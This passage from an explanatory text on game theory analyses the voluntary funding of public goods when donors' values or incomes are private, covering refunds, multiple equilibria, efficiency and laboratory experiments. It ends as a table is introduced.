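The 1998 working paper by Menezes and colleagues mistakenly gives this share as 2/3. Its proof adds to the triangle a square, with an area of 1/9, in which one donor's value is below 1/3 and the other's is above 2/3. Under the paper's own strategy, the project fails there because the low-value donor pledges nothing and the other pledges at most 2/3. Without the square, the share is 4/9. The abstract of the published version, *Private provision of discrete public goods with incomplete information* (2001), gives no figure for this share but reports a new proof that the equilibria are ex post inefficient.

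The working paper also observes that the share does not depend on the project's cost, which remains true after the correction. For any cost c from 1 up to 2, the strategy is to pledge (2c − 1)/6 + v/2 when v is at least (2c − 1)/3. The project goes ahead with probability 2(2 − c)²/9 and is worthwhile with probability (2 − c)²/2, so the share is always 4/9. Menezes and colleagues conclude that an outside grant towards the cost has no effect on the probability of provision, but this is true only of the share. A grant that cuts the cost from 1.5 to 1 raises the overall probability of provision from 6% to 22%.

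The share of worthwhile projects that go unbuilt overstates the lost benefit, because the projects the donors fail to fund are the least valuable ones. If the donors built the project whenever it was worth building, the average net benefit would be 1/6, counting cases where nothing is built as zero. In this equilibrium it is 10/81, or 74% of the maximum. The donors receive 8/81, and the provider keeps the other 2/81 as excess pledges.

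No equilibrium of the game avoids the loss entirely. An ex post efficient equilibrium would have to fund the project even when the two values totalled exactly 1, for example 0.3 and 0.7. Since nobody pledges more than their value, the donors would then have to pledge 0.3 and 0.7, and by the same reasoning every donor would have to pledge their full value. But if Ben did so, a pledge of x from Ann would succeed with probability x. If her value were v, her expected gain would be (v − x)x, which is largest at x = v/2, so she would pledge only half her value. In a 2000 revision, Menezes and colleagues prove more generally that neither subscription games nor contribution games have ex post efficient equilibria.

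### Equal shares and other splits

The same game has a much simpler equilibrium, in which each donor pledges 1/2 if their value is at least 1/2 and nothing otherwise. If Ben follows this rule, he pledges 1/2 half of the time, and the only pledges worth considering for Ann are 0, 1/2 and 1. Her expected gain from pledging 1/2 is (v − 1/2)/2, which is positive exactly when her value v is above 1/2. She never gains from pledging 1, so her best reply is to follow the same rule as Ben.

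This is a cutoff strategy like those in the volunteer's dilemma, but here the cutoff is the donor's share of the cost. Ann gains nothing by waiting, because Ben never builds the project by himself. The project goes ahead when both values are at least 1/2, which has probability 1/4, so the donors fund half of the worthwhile projects. They do slightly better than under the increasing rule, although each donor's contribution depends only on whether their value is at least 1/2. Two donors with values of 0.6 now fund the project. Donors with values of 0.9 and 0.45 now fail to fund it, whereas they would have succeeded under the increasing rule.

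The shares need not be equal. For example, Ann can pledge 0.8 whenever her value is at least 0.8, and Ben can pledge 0.2 whenever his is at least 0.2. If Ann's share is s and Ben's is 1 − s, she pledges with probability 1 − s and he pledges with probability s, so the project goes ahead with probability s(1 − s). Every s between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium, by the same argument as for equal shares. The chance of success is highest at s = 1/2 and falls towards zero as one donor's share approaches the whole cost.

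Both donors always pledging nothing is also an equilibrium, though again one in weakly dominated strategies.

| Equilibrium | Project goes ahead | Share of worthwhile projects funded | Expected gain of the two donors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge 1/6 + v/2 from a value of 1/3 | 22% | 44% | 0.099 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 50% | 0.125 |
| Shares of 0.8 and 0.2 | 16% | 32% | 0.080 |
| Both pledge nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |
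| *Known values, efficient equilibrium* | *50%* | *100%* | *0.167* |

Other symmetric equilibria have more than one step. For example, both donors can pledge 1/3 at values from 1/3 to about 0.805 and 2/3 at higher values. Two small pledges fail, a small and a large one exactly cover the cost, and two large ones exceed it by 1/3. A donor with a value of 0.805 is indifferent between the small pledge, which succeeds 20% of the time, and the large one, which succeeds 67% of the time. A similar equilibrium exists for every small pledge between 0 and 1/2, with the large pledge making up the difference to 1.

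With more than two donors, even the increasing equilibrium is hard to find, because Ann's chance of success depends on the sum of several pledges, and she can work out the distribution of that sum only if she knows the others' full strategies. Menezes and colleagues therefore solved the general case only for rules in which everyone who pledges gives the same amount. If three donors want the project that costs 1, two of them can pay for it with pledges of 1/2. Donors then pledge only if their value is at least 0.64, because someone who values the project at 0.55 would rather hope that the other two pay. The project goes ahead 29% of the time, although it is worth building 83% of the time. Alternatively, each donor can pledge 1/3 if their value is at least 1/3. The project then needs all three pledges and goes ahead 30% of the time.

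### Why the number of equilibria matters

With known values, donors fund the project in all of Bagnoli and Lipman's surviving equilibria whenever its total value exceeds its cost, so we can predict whether it will be built without knowing which equilibrium they play. With private values, whether the project goes ahead depends on the equilibrium. The theory allows success rates from 0% to at least 25% for the same donors, cost and distribution of values.

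The theory also predicts little about individual pledges. A donor who values the project at 0.55 pledges 0.44 under the increasing rule, 0.5 under equal shares, 0.2 if the donor's agreed share is 0.2, and nothing if it is 0.8. Almost any pledge below the donor's value is consistent with some equilibrium, so data on pledges can hardly refute the theory unless the researcher first specifies which equilibrium to test.

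Eliminating dominated strategies now rules out fewer pledges. When Ann knew that Ben's value was 0.6, she could rule out any pledge of 0.6 or more from him, and so any pledge of 0.4 or less of her own. When his value may be 0.95, he may pledge 0.9, and then her best pledge is 0.1. She can still rule out pledging zero, but not small positive amounts.

Like the theorist, donors cannot tell from the game alone which equilibrium to expect. If Ann follows equal shares while Ben follows the increasing rule, she pledges 1/2 with probability 1/2, and he pledges at least 1/2 only when his value is 2/3 or more. The project then goes ahead with probability 1/6, which is lower than if both had used the same rule, whichever it was.

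The donors also disagree on which equilibrium is best. Donors with values between 1/3 and about 0.545 expect to gain more under the increasing rule, because an equal share is too high for them. Donors with higher values expect to gain more under equal shares, where nobody overpays. Both donors would choose equal shares before learning their values, but they pledge after learning them.

In *Profit-Maximizing Sale of a Discrete Public Good*, Barbieri and Malueg (2008) describe a "vast multiplicity" of equilibria, even among symmetric ones in which pledges vary continuously with value wherever the project has a chance of being funded. The shape of the strategy depends on the lowest value at which a donor is assumed to pledge. In *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (2009), they obtain a unique equilibrium by making the project's cost uncertain too.

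### The provider's interest

One reason to take the increasing equilibrium seriously is that it benefits the provider, who keeps the excess. Barbieri and Malueg consider a seller who knows the project's true cost, c, and announces the total that the pledges must reach. They show that with uniform values on 0 to 1, a target of (3c + 2)/4 earns the seller the highest profit that any selling rule allows, provided the buyers then use the increasing equilibrium.

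A provider with a true cost of 2/3 should therefore ask for a total of 1, the case worked out above. The expected profit is 0.099, compared with 0.083 under equal shares, which would bring more sales but no excess. A provider whose true cost is 1 should ask for 1.25, which reduces the chance that the project goes ahead from 22% to 12.5%. The provider behaves like a monopolist, who raises the price and sells less often.

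Barbieri and Malueg also derive which distributions of values allow pledges to rise linearly with value. One family consists of exponential distributions whose lowest value is above zero. In the other, values run from 0 to 1 and the chance that a donor's value exceeds v is (1 − v)ʳ. High values are common when r is low, and r = 1 gives the uniform distribution. When the project costs 1, their formulas give the following equilibria.

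| r | Chance of a value above 1/2 | Pledge | Lowest value that pledges | Project goes ahead if values total at least | Share of worthwhile projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 71% | 4/15 + v/3 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 1/6 + v/2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 44% |
| 2 | 25% | 1/12 + 2v/3 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 32% |

A donor with a value of 0.9 pledges 0.68 when high values are rare but only 0.57 when they are common, because the other donor then probably has a high value too and can be left to pay more of the cost. These lower pledges mean that a pair of donors needs a higher total value to fund the project. Funding still succeeds more often when high values are common, because more pairs reach that higher total.

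### The dispute over efficiency

Ex post inefficiency is a weak criticism of the subscription game, because donors with private values have reasons to understate them under other funding rules too. Interim incentive efficiency is a fairer standard because it compares the game only with rules subject to the same problem.

Laussel and Palfrey (2003), in *Efficient Equilibria in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism with Private Information*, applied this standard to the game with two donors and refunds. They sorted its equilibria into step functions, "regular" equilibria and "semi-regular" equilibria. They found that step functions, which include equal shares, are never interim incentive efficient. For uniform values, they reported efficient regular equilibria when the project's cost is high enough and efficient semi-regular equilibria when it is low enough. If both claims held, a simple fund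 drive could do as well as the best-designed rule for cheap and expensive projects, at least if donors played one of these efficient equilibria.

Barbieri and Malueg (2008), in *Private Provision of a Discrete Public Good*, overturned the claim about cheap projects. They showed that the semi-regular equilibria do not exist, and they found continuous equilibria that earlier work had missed, in which pledges rise with value up to some maximum and then stay flat. By their summary, no equilibrium is interim incentive efficient when values are uniform on 0 to 1 and the cost is below 1, but Laussel and Palfrey's positive result for costs above 1 stands.

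Barbieri and Malueg argue that, for cheap projects, an efficient equilibrium would have to meet two conflicting requirements. All donors above some value would have to pledge the same maximum amount. Pledges would also have to be continuous in value, starting from zero at a value of zero, with no group of low-value donors who all pledge nothing. They prove that a strategy that starts this way must keep rising all the way to the highest value, so it cannot meet the first requirement. The proof covers every continuous distribution on 0 to 1 with a positive density at zero, not only the uniform one.

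A project that costs exactly 1 lies on the border between the two results. Barbieri and Malueg found that equilibria made of straight-line pieces are not incentive efficient, so the project's increasing equilibrium, 1/6 + v/2, is not incentive efficient in any case. That strategy maximises the seller's profit but does not meet the efficiency standard that concerns the donors.

The remaining positive result is narrow. Laussel and Palfrey proved it for uniform values and a range of costs, and inefficient equilibria exist alongside the efficient ones, so donors would still have to coordinate on an efficient one. Martimort and Moreira (2010), in *Common agency and public good provision under asymmetric information*, studied a related game in which each contributor offers an agent a schedule of payments for producing the good. According to their abstract, equilibria are always ex post inefficient,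 and they are interim efficient if and only if the distribution of types has a linear hazard rate. The hazard rate is the density at a value divided by the chance of a higher value, f(v)/(1 − F(v)) in the notation above. In an earlier draft they conjectured that interim efficiency never holds outside such special cases, so fund drives may be efficient only under special distributions.

### Hiding other people's values in the laboratory

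If private values cause these failures, telling people one another's values should make them more successful. *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* (Marks and Croson, 1999) tested this with undergraduates at Longwood College in Virginia. In each group of five, the members valued a project at 20, 30, 55, 65 and 80 cents. In each of 25 rounds, every subject received 55 tokens worth a cent each and chose how many to contribute to the project. If the group raised at least 125 tokens, each member received their value. Otherwise they got their tokens back. Subjects lost any tokens raised above 125, as in the game between Ann and Ben. The members of each group and their values stayed the same throughout.

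Marks and Croson ran five groups under each of three conditions. In one, subjects knew all five values. In another, they knew only their own value and the total of all five, $2.50, from which they could work out a proportional share of the cost. In the third, they knew only their own value.

| What subjects knew | Rounds funded | Range across the five groups | Rounds in a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
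| All five values | 48% | 36% to 68% | 4% |
| Own value and the total | 56% | 32% to 76% | 5% |
| Own value only | 54% | 44% to 76% | 6% |

The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, and if anything the groups with less information did better. Average contributions were 123.5 tokens when subjects knew all the values and about one token more in each of the other conditions. Contributions moved towards 125 over time when subjects knew all the values or only their own, but not when they knew the total. Marks and Croson concluded that a little knowledge can be a dangerous thing, but with five groups in each condition, this difference in how contributions moved may be due to chance.

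The small number of groups also limits the main finding. Success rates varied far more between groups in the same condition than between conditions, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect of private information.

A larger problem is that the condition in which subjects knew only their own value is not quite a Bayesian game. Subjects did not know the distribution from which the others' values were drawn, so they lacked the common prior that is required for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium prediction. Marks and Croson instead compared all three conditions with the Nash equilibria for known values. Subjects also played 25 rounds with the same partners and could adjust to one another's pledges, whereas Ann and Ben pledge only once. Finally, the project was worth twice its cost, whereas Ann and Ben's is worth only its cost on average.

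The success rate with known values is more surprising. In Bagnoli and Lipman's refined equilibria, such a group always funds the project, but these groups funded it less than half of the time. Success rates in earlier experiments with known values and refunds varied widely. Marks and Croson report a rate of 86% for groups of five in a 1991 study by Bagnoli and McKee, and rates from 43% to 57% in a 1989 study by Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker.

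Difficulty coordinating is a plausible explanation for the low rate. Even when subjects know all the values, many divisions of the 125 tokens are equilibria, and each subject has to guess which one the others have in mind. Groups reached an equilibrium of any kind in only 18 of the 375 rounds. The added uncertainty from hiding the values may have made so little difference because subjects were already far from solving this problem.

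## A fixed-cost project without refunds

Without refunds, Ann pays her gift whether or not the project goes ahead. If the project is worth v to her and succeeds with probability P, her expected payoff from a gift of x is vP − x, compared with (v − x)P with refunds. The difference, (1 − P)x, is the money she expects to lose on failed attempts. This loss is largest when success is unlikely, which is when donors know little about each other.

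### Why giving collapses

Suppose the project costs between 1 and 2, and Ann's and Ben's values are drawn independently from a distribution F between 0 and 1, so neither would pay for it alone. Menezes and colleagues prove that both always give nothing if F(z) ≥ z for every z between 0 and 1. This condition means that high values are no more common than under the uniform distribution, for which F(z) = z.

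The proof starts from the fact that Ben never gives more than the project is worth to him, because he would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. If Ann gives x, the project needs at least c − x from Ben, so his value must be at least c − x. If x is below c − 1, that is impossible and her gift is lost. Otherwise the chance is at most 1 − F(c − x), which is at most 1 − c + x. Her expected gain is therefore no more than

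v(1 − c + x) − x = −v(c − 1) − (1 − v)x.

For any positive v, the first term is negative and the second is never positive, so every gift loses money on average. Ann therefore gives nothing, and the same is true of Ben.

Ann has to give c − 1 before the project has any chance, and the chance can never exceed the amount she gives beyond that, so on average she can't earn back the first c − 1. If the cost is 1.2, for example, a gift of 0.6 funds the project at most 40% of the time, which is worth at most 0.4 to her.

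This argument assumes only that Ben does not overpay. Donors therefore cannot get the project funded by splitting the cost unevenly or randomising, and they have no coordination problem to solve. With refunds and a cost of 1.2, equal shares would fund the project 16% of the time, half as often as it is worth building. Without refunds, it is never funded. Menezes and colleagues also conclude, in the abstract of the published version, that refunds are better when the cost is high enough.

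### The same project with known values

Refunds matter much less when values are known. As in the 0-or-1 example, every split that covers the cost exactly and charges nobody more than their value is an equilibrium with or without refunds, because nobody collects a refund in these equilibria.

Removing refunds makes the equilibrium with no gifts more stable. If Ann pledges half the cost and Ben pledges nothing, she gets her money back with refunds but loses it without them, so without refunds giving nothing is strictly her best reply. Arguments like Bagnoli and Lipman's exclude dominated pledges and unlikely mistakes to rule out equilibria in which the project fails, but they cannot rule out an equilibrium in which any player who deviates alone is strictly worse off.

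Donors also often underprovide a discrete public good in every Nash equilibrium if they do not know its cost when they give, according to Nitzan and Romano's *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* (1990). For some distributions of the cost, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty is enough to cause this.

### Values bunched near the top

Donors with private values can still give in equilibrium if each is confident enough that the other's value is high. Suppose that Ben gives half the cost, c/2, with probability α and nothing otherwise. If Ann's value is v, her expected gain from giving the other half is vα − c/2, so she gives if v is at least c/(2α). In equilibrium, the probability that a donor's value reaches this cutoff must equal α.

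In an example by Menezes and colleagues, the project costs 1.5 and the chance that a donor's value is at most x is x¹³. Values average 0.93, and the project is worth building more than 99% of the time. In one equilibrium, each donor gives 0.75 if their value is at least 0.846, which happens with probability 0.887, so the project succeeds 79% of the time. In another, the cutoff is 0.782 and the project succeeds 92% of the time. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

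The equilibrium with a cutoff of 0.846 is unstable. If Ann expects Ben's cutoff to be 0.86, her own best cutoff is 0.873. If Ben expects that, his best cutoff is higher still, and repeating this reasoning raises both cutoffs until neither player gives. If Ann instead expects a cutoff slightly below 0.846, the same reasoning lowers both cutoffs to 0.782.

Even these optimistic donors can fund the project with equal gifts only if it costs no more than about 1.52, although it is worth 1.86 to them together on average. A power below 13 makes high values less common and lowers this limit. Below a power of about 3.4, equal gifts cannot cover any cost above 1.

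### A cost that one donor can cover

When the project costs less than 1, a donor who wants it enough can pay for all of it. Suppose that values are uniform between 0 and 1, the cost is 0.3, and Ben gives either 0.3 or nothing. A smaller gift from Ann is then useless, because Ben either makes it unnecessary or leaves it insufficient. She compares v − 0.3, from paying, with v times the chance that Ben pays. Menezes and colleagues show that there is an equilibrium in which each donor pays the whole cost if their value is above a cutoff λ, where

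λF(λ) = c.

With these numbers λ² = 0.3, so the cutoff is 0.548. The project is worth building 95.5% of the time but goes ahead only 70% of the time. Both donors pay 20% of the time, even though one payment would be enough. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, with private benefits in place of private costs. The same equilibrium exists with refunds, and Barbieri and Malueg call it "all-or-nothing".

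The two cutoffs need not be equal. In the uniform case, any pair whose product is 0.3 is an equilibrium, including one in which Ann pays whenever her value is above 0.3 and Ben never pays. The project goes ahead 70% of the time in all of these equilibria, but the cost is never paid twice in the one where only Ann pays.

For n donors, the cutoff λ satisfies λF(λ)ⁿ⁻¹ = c. With uniform values, the probability that at least one donor pays is then 1 − c for any group size. When c = 0.3, ten donors have a cutoff of 0.887 and each pays with probability 11%, so they also fund the project 70% of the time, even though their combined value for it averages 5.

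### Gifts that rise with value

Menezes and colleagues also propose an equilibrium for two donors with uniform values in which gifts rise gradually with value, if the cost c is below 1/e, or about 0.368. A donor with value v gives c + k·ln v, or nothing if that is negative, where k satisfies k·ln k = −c. At a cost of 0.3, k can be 0.168 or 0.613. With k = 0.168, donors start to give at a value of 0.168, and the gift rises to 0.183 at a value of 0.5 and 0.3 at a value of 1.

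This is not an equilibrium of the game as the paper defines it. Suppose that Ben follows the rule and Ann's value is 0.9.

| Ann's gift | Chance that the project goes ahead | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.426 |
| 0.282 (the rule) | 81% | 0.449 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.600 |

The rule gives her the best gift below 0.3, but paying the whole cost is better. If she gives just under 0.3, the project still needs a little from Ben, who gives nothing in the 17% of cases where his value is below 0.168. Giving 0.018 more removes that risk. The equations behind the rule only test whether a slightly larger or smaller gift would be better, so they don't account for the jump in the probability of funding when she pays the whole cost.

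Every donor with a value above 1/e would rather pay the full cost of 0.3. The other solution, k = 0.613, does worse, since a donor with a value of 0.9 expects a payoff of 0.05 from following it and 0.6 from paying in full. Equal gifts of 0.15 also fail, because the same donor expects at most 0.585 from them, which is less than 0.6.

The rising rule would work if the organiser required a gift from both donors, since neither could then complete the project alone. It can also work without this condition if no donor's value is close to zero. Suppose values are uniform between 0.5 and 1.5 and the cost is still 0.3. In one equilibrium, a donor with value v gives 0.472·ln(v/0.5) up to a value of 0.944, and 0.3 above that. Only a donor with the lowest possible value gives nothing, so the chance of success no longer jumps at a gift of 0.3. The project goes ahead 92% of the time, compared with 88%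 in the all-or-nothing equilibrium for the same values. Barbieri and Malueg make a similar point about the game with refunds, where the common assumption that values start at zero also affects which equilibria exist.

### Efficiency without refunds

Two of these equilibria are not interim incentive efficient when judged by the donors' own welfare. Where nobody contributes, switching to equal shares with refunds helps every donor whose value is above half the cost and hurts nobody.

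The all-or-nothing equilibrium with equal cutoffs can also be improved if the organiser still requires only one offer of 0.3 but charges each donor 0.15 when both offer. With uniform values, the cutoff for offering falls from 0.548 to 0.469 and the project goes ahead 78% of the time. Donors who offer expect to pay 0.22 instead of 0.3, and donors who do not offer are more likely to get the project free. Every donor with a positive value gains, and only the provider loses, because it no longer keeps the duplicate payments.

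Efficient equilibria must therefore come from other strategies or other distributions of values. A separate 2008 paper by Barbieri and Malueg (*Economic Theory*) studies efficient equilibria of the contribution game, using interim incentive efficiency as the standard. Equilibria with continuously varying gifts are easier to describe in this game than in the one with refunds. Barbieri and Malueg report that they all come from cutting off and shifting one basic function.

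### Refunds in the laboratory

Menezes and colleagues cite two sets of experiments as evidence that refunds help to fund projects, but only one set compares refunds with no refunds. Bagnoli and McKee (1991), in *Voluntary Contribution Games*, returned contributions whenever a group missed its threshold and did not run a version without refunds. Their results, including the 86% success rate that Marks and Croson cite, supported the prediction of efficient provision. However, several groups played at once and could compare their totals after each period, which may have encouraged them to compete. Bagnoli, Ben-David and McKee (1992), in *Voluntary provision of public goods*, ran a follow-up in which groups could buy several units of the good, and the predicted efficient outcomes did not consistently occur.

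In *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, Cadsby and Maynes (1999) directly compared sessions that refunded contributions to failed projects with sessions that did not. They ran 45 sessions with business and economics students at two Canadian universities. In each session, ten students played the same game together for 14 or 25 periods. Each student received 10 tokens per period. In 33 sessions, students could contribute any part of their tokens, and in the other 12 they could contribute all or nothing. If the group reached its threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, every member received the same reward, which varied between sessions.

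The table covers the sessions where students could give any amount. Because rewards strongly affected success, it includes only those sessions whose reward Cadsby and Maynes used both with and without refunds at that threshold.

| Threshold in tokens | Periods funded without refunds | Periods funded with refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% (4 sessions) | 41% (3 sessions) |
| 50 | 14% (10 sessions) | 38% (4 sessions) |
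| 75 | 8% (3 sessions) | 24% (4 sessions) |

In the regressions, refunds significantly increased provision in the last five periods at thresholds of 50 and 75, but not at 25. A higher threshold requires a larger contribution from each person, so without refunds each has more to lose if the others give too little. Raising the threshold reduced contributions only in the sessions without refunds.

The difference is clearest at a threshold of 50 tokens and a reward of 7.5 tokens each, where the group would receive 75 tokens in total for contributing 50. One group without refunds contributed 39 tokens per period in the first five periods and almost nothing in the last ten, and never funded the good. A group with refunds stayed between 45 and 50 tokens throughout and funded it in 7 of 25 periods. Cadsby and Maynes suggest that in both versions some people try to get away with giving less. Without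 refunds, the others then stop giving for fear of losing their money, whereas with refunds they can keep trying without that risk.

Of two groups with the same threshold of 50, a reward of 30 and no refunds, one funded the good in 1 of its 25 periods and the other in 11. In the less successful group, two of the ten members gave almost nothing throughout. Groups often reached an equilibrium and then left it, apparently because some members wanted others to pay more.

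Neither experiment tests the collapse result, because neither hid people's values. Bagnoli and McKee told every member of a group the others' incomes and valuations. Cadsby and Maynes gave everyone the same tokens and reward, and the students' information slips stated the others' incomes and the size of the group's reward. When values are known, funding the project and failing to fund it are both possible equilibrium outcomes, with or without refunds. The advantage of refunds in these sessions is therefore evidence about which equilibrium groups move towards.

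An experiment on the collapse would have to draw each subject's value privately from a distribution they all know, and set a cost that no one would pay alone. It would also need a comparison group with known values, because some of Cadsby and Maynes's groups stopped giving when there were no refunds, even though all values were known.

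## A public good of any size, with private incomes

Every project so far has had a fixed cost, and gifts beyond that cost bought nothing. Many public goods can instead be provided in any amount. For example, each extra dollar given to a public radio station buys a little more airtime. A donor must then decide how much to give up for slightly more of the good, and this depends on how much money the donor has.

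Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, gave the standard model of voluntary giving to a public good of any size. Person i has income wᵢ, gives gᵢ and keeps xᵢ = wᵢ − gᵢ for private consumption. The public good G is the sum of all gifts, and person i's payoff uᵢ(xᵢ, G) rises with both xᵢ and G. Everyone knows everyone's income.

### Known incomes and neutrality

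Suppose that Ann's payoff is her private consumption times the public good, x·G. If Ben gives g_B, her payoff from giving g is

(w − g)(g + g_B).

The two brackets add up to w + g_B whatever Ann gives, so, as with the pledges in the uniform subscription game, their product is largest when they are equal. Ann gives until what she keeps equals the whole public good, G, so she gives (w − g_B)/2, or nothing if that is negative. If Ben does the same and both give something, each keeps an amount equal to G. Their joint income is therefore 3G, and the public good is one third of it.

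If Ann has 1.4 and Ben has 1.6, she gives 0.4, he gives 0.6, and the total is 1. If 0.1 is then moved from Ben to Ann, both have 1.5, each gives 0.5, and the total is still 1. Ann gives 0.1 more and Ben gives 0.1 less, so each still keeps 1 for private use.

This is the *neutrality* result, which Peter Warr established in 1983 and Bergstrom and colleagues extended. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof that does not depend on a particular payoff. The proof assumes that the public good is normal, meaning that people want more of it when they have more to spend.

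Ann can be thought of as choosing the total G, with her own income plus Ben's gift to spend. Because the good is normal, each value of G corresponds to exactly one value of that sum, which we can call φ_A(G). Adding this relation up over m contributors gives

(total income of the contributors) + (m − 1)G = φ₁(G) + … + φₘ(G).

The equation depends on incomes only through their total. Because the equilibrium is unique, a transfer that doesn't change the total doesn't change G. With the payoff x·G, each φ(G) is 2G, and for Ann and Ben the equation becomes 3 + G = 4G.

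The transfer must not take more from anyone than they were giving. If 0.6 moves from Ann to Ben, leaving 0.8 and 2.2, Ann would have to make a negative gift to undo it. She gives nothing instead, Ben gives 1.1, and the total rises.

Because of neutrality, contributors with the same preferences end up with the same private consumption and the same payoff, however unequal their incomes. Faias and colleagues point out that these contributors do not care which of them receives an extra dollar. Moving income from people who give nothing to a contributor can leave everybody better off, as Cornes and Sandler showed in 2000. Suppose one person has an income of 4 and ten others have 1 each. Only the rich person gives, the total is 2, and each of the others has a payoff of 1 times 2, or 2. If each of the ten hands over 0.1, the rich person's income rises to 5 and the gift to 2.5. The ten now have payoffs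 of 0.9 times 2.5, or 2.25. None of them would hand over the 0.1 alone, since a single transfer raises the public good by only 0.05.

The equilibrium is still inefficient. Ann and Ben's payoffs add up to (3 − G)G, which is largest at G = 1.5, but they provide only 1.

### Incomes that others cannot see

Now let each income be 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently, and let each person see only their own. This is the Bayesian version of the model, in which a person's income is their type. Ann no longer knows Ben's gift, but she knows his strategy and can work out his average gift, Ḡ. Her expected payoff from giving g is

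(w − g)(g + Ḡ).

This is the earlier expression with the average in place of the gift, so her best reply is (w − Ḡ)/2. If Ben uses the same rule, his average gift must satisfy Ḡ = (1.5 − Ḡ)/2, because 1.5 is the average income. The solution is Ḡ = 0.5, and the equilibrium gift is

w/2 − 1/4.

A person with an income of 1 gives 0.25, and a person with an income of 2 gives 0.75.

| Incomes | Probability | Gifts, known incomes | Total | Gifts, private incomes | Total |
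|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.50 |

The average total is 1 whether incomes are known or private, but it varies more when they are private. When incomes are known, each person gives more if the other is poor and less if the other is rich, which offsets part of the difference in income. When incomes are private, each can respond only to the average. Two poor people then give less than they would if they knew each other's incomes, because each allows for the chance that the other is rich, and two rich people give more.

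Private information therefore moves welfare from the poor to the rich. Someone with an income of 1 expects a payoff of 0.56, against 0.72 if incomes were known, because they can no longer stop giving when the other person turns out to be rich. Someone with an income of 2 expects 1.56 instead of 1.39. Averaged over both incomes, the payoff is slightly higher with private information, 1.063 against 1.056, because the extra giving happens when there is most money to share. The highest possible average is 1.188, and the shortfall here comes from free riding rather than private information.

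The equal averages depend on no one wanting to give less than zero when incomes are known. If the two possible incomes are 1 and 4, a poor person who knows that the other is rich would like to give a negative amount but can only give zero. As a result, the average total is 1.83 with known incomes and 1.67 with private ones.

In larger groups, the poor stop giving. With five people and incomes of 1 or 2, the others' expected gifts add up to 1, so a person with an income of 1 gives nothing. With ten people, only the rich give. They give 0.31 each, and the total averages 1.54, although the best total would average 7.5.

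### When the average is enough

In general, a donor who does not know the others' incomes needs to know the whole distribution of their gifts to choose her own. Suppose that Ann's income is 2 and her payoff is x·√G, so each extra unit of the public good adds less than the last. If Ben is certain to give 0.5, her best gift is 0.333. If he gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance, her best gift is about 0.358, although his average gift is the same. With n donors, each would have to combine the distributions of n − 1 gifts, and those distributions are not known until the equilibrium has been found.

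Barbieri and Malueg (2014), in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2016, asked which payoffs avoid this problem. Ann decides by comparing what she loses when she keeps a little less with what she gains when the public good is a little larger. If that difference is a straight-line function of G, she can replace G by its average without changing the answer. They proved that this happens exactly when the payoff has the form

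u(x, G) = H(x) + K(x)·G + v(x + G),

where H, K and v are functions of one variable. The last term is harmless because x + G is Ann's income plus the others' gifts, which she cannot affect.

The payoff x·G has this form, with K(x) = x and the other two functions zero. The payoffs xᵅ·G and xᵅ + G and quadratic payoffs also have it, but x·√G does not. The class is less restrictive than it looks because a quadratic can approximate any smooth payoff over a small range, though the approximation may be poor when incomes vary a lot.

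Within this class, and under conditions that make both goods normal, the equilibrium is unique for any number of people and any independent distributions of income. This is because each person's strategy depends on a single number, the expected total of the others' gifts. The larger we assume the expected total from everyone to be, the smaller each person's own expected gift must be. The sum of these expected gifts therefore falls as the assumed total rises, so the two can be equal at only one value. Barbieri and Malueg also assume that nobody would ever give away their whole income and that at least one person would sometimes give if nobody else did.

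Uniqueness is harder to obtain for other payoffs. The same paper cites Bag and Roy (2008), who could not guarantee it in general even for two people with two possible types each. In *Bayesian Equilibrium in a Public Good Economy*, by Hon-snir, Shitovitz and Spiegel (2010), consumers have private information about their future endowments and fix their private consumption before they know the state of the world. The rest of their endowment goes to the public good. (If Ann is certain of her own income, choosing what to keep is the same as choosing what to give.) An equilibrium exists if the goods are normal. It is unique if the consumers can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows, or if there are only two kinds of consumer. The first condition excludes the example above, where Ann and Ben each know something the other does not.

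### Neutrality with private incomes

Gradstein, Nitzan and Slutsky (1994), in *Neutrality and the private provision of public goods with incomplete information*, found that neutrality still largely holds when incomes are private. This further requires that every type of every person gives something, and that the redistribution neither reveals information nor reduces the value of the information people already have.

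If Ann pays Ben 0.1 whatever their incomes, the transfer is neutral. Both of her types give 0.1 less, both of his give 0.1 more, and the total is unchanged for every pair of incomes. If she pays him 0.3, the first condition fails, because a poor Ann was giving only 0.25 and cannot cut her gift by 0.3. The average total rises to about 1.014.

The second condition matters when a transfer depends on incomes. Suppose that an official sees both incomes and moves 0.5 from the richer person to the poorer whenever they differ. When money moves, Ann and Ben both learn that they now have 1.5 each, and they give 1 in total, as before. When no money moves, each learns that the other has the same income. Two poor people then give 0.67 in total instead of 0.5, and two rich people give 1.33 instead of 1.5, although their incomes have not changed. The third condition seems to exclude transfers that depend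 on facts Ann cannot observe, since these would leave her unsure of her own income when she gives.

A proportional income tax whose proceeds are returned as equal payments to everyone also narrows the range of incomes that Ann might have, so Ben is less uncertain about her income. Whether this changes her average gift depends on the shape of her strategy. If her gift rises linearly with income, as it does with the payoff x·G, only her average income matters. If her strategy is convex, her gift rises faster at higher incomes, so a narrower spread of incomes lowers her average gift. If her strategy is concave, a narrower spread raises it.

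Barbieri and Malueg illustrate this with two people, incomes of 1, 1.5 or 2, and the payoff xᵇ + xᵃ·G. The strategy is concave if a > b, convex if a < b, and linear if a = b. The table gives each person's expected gift.

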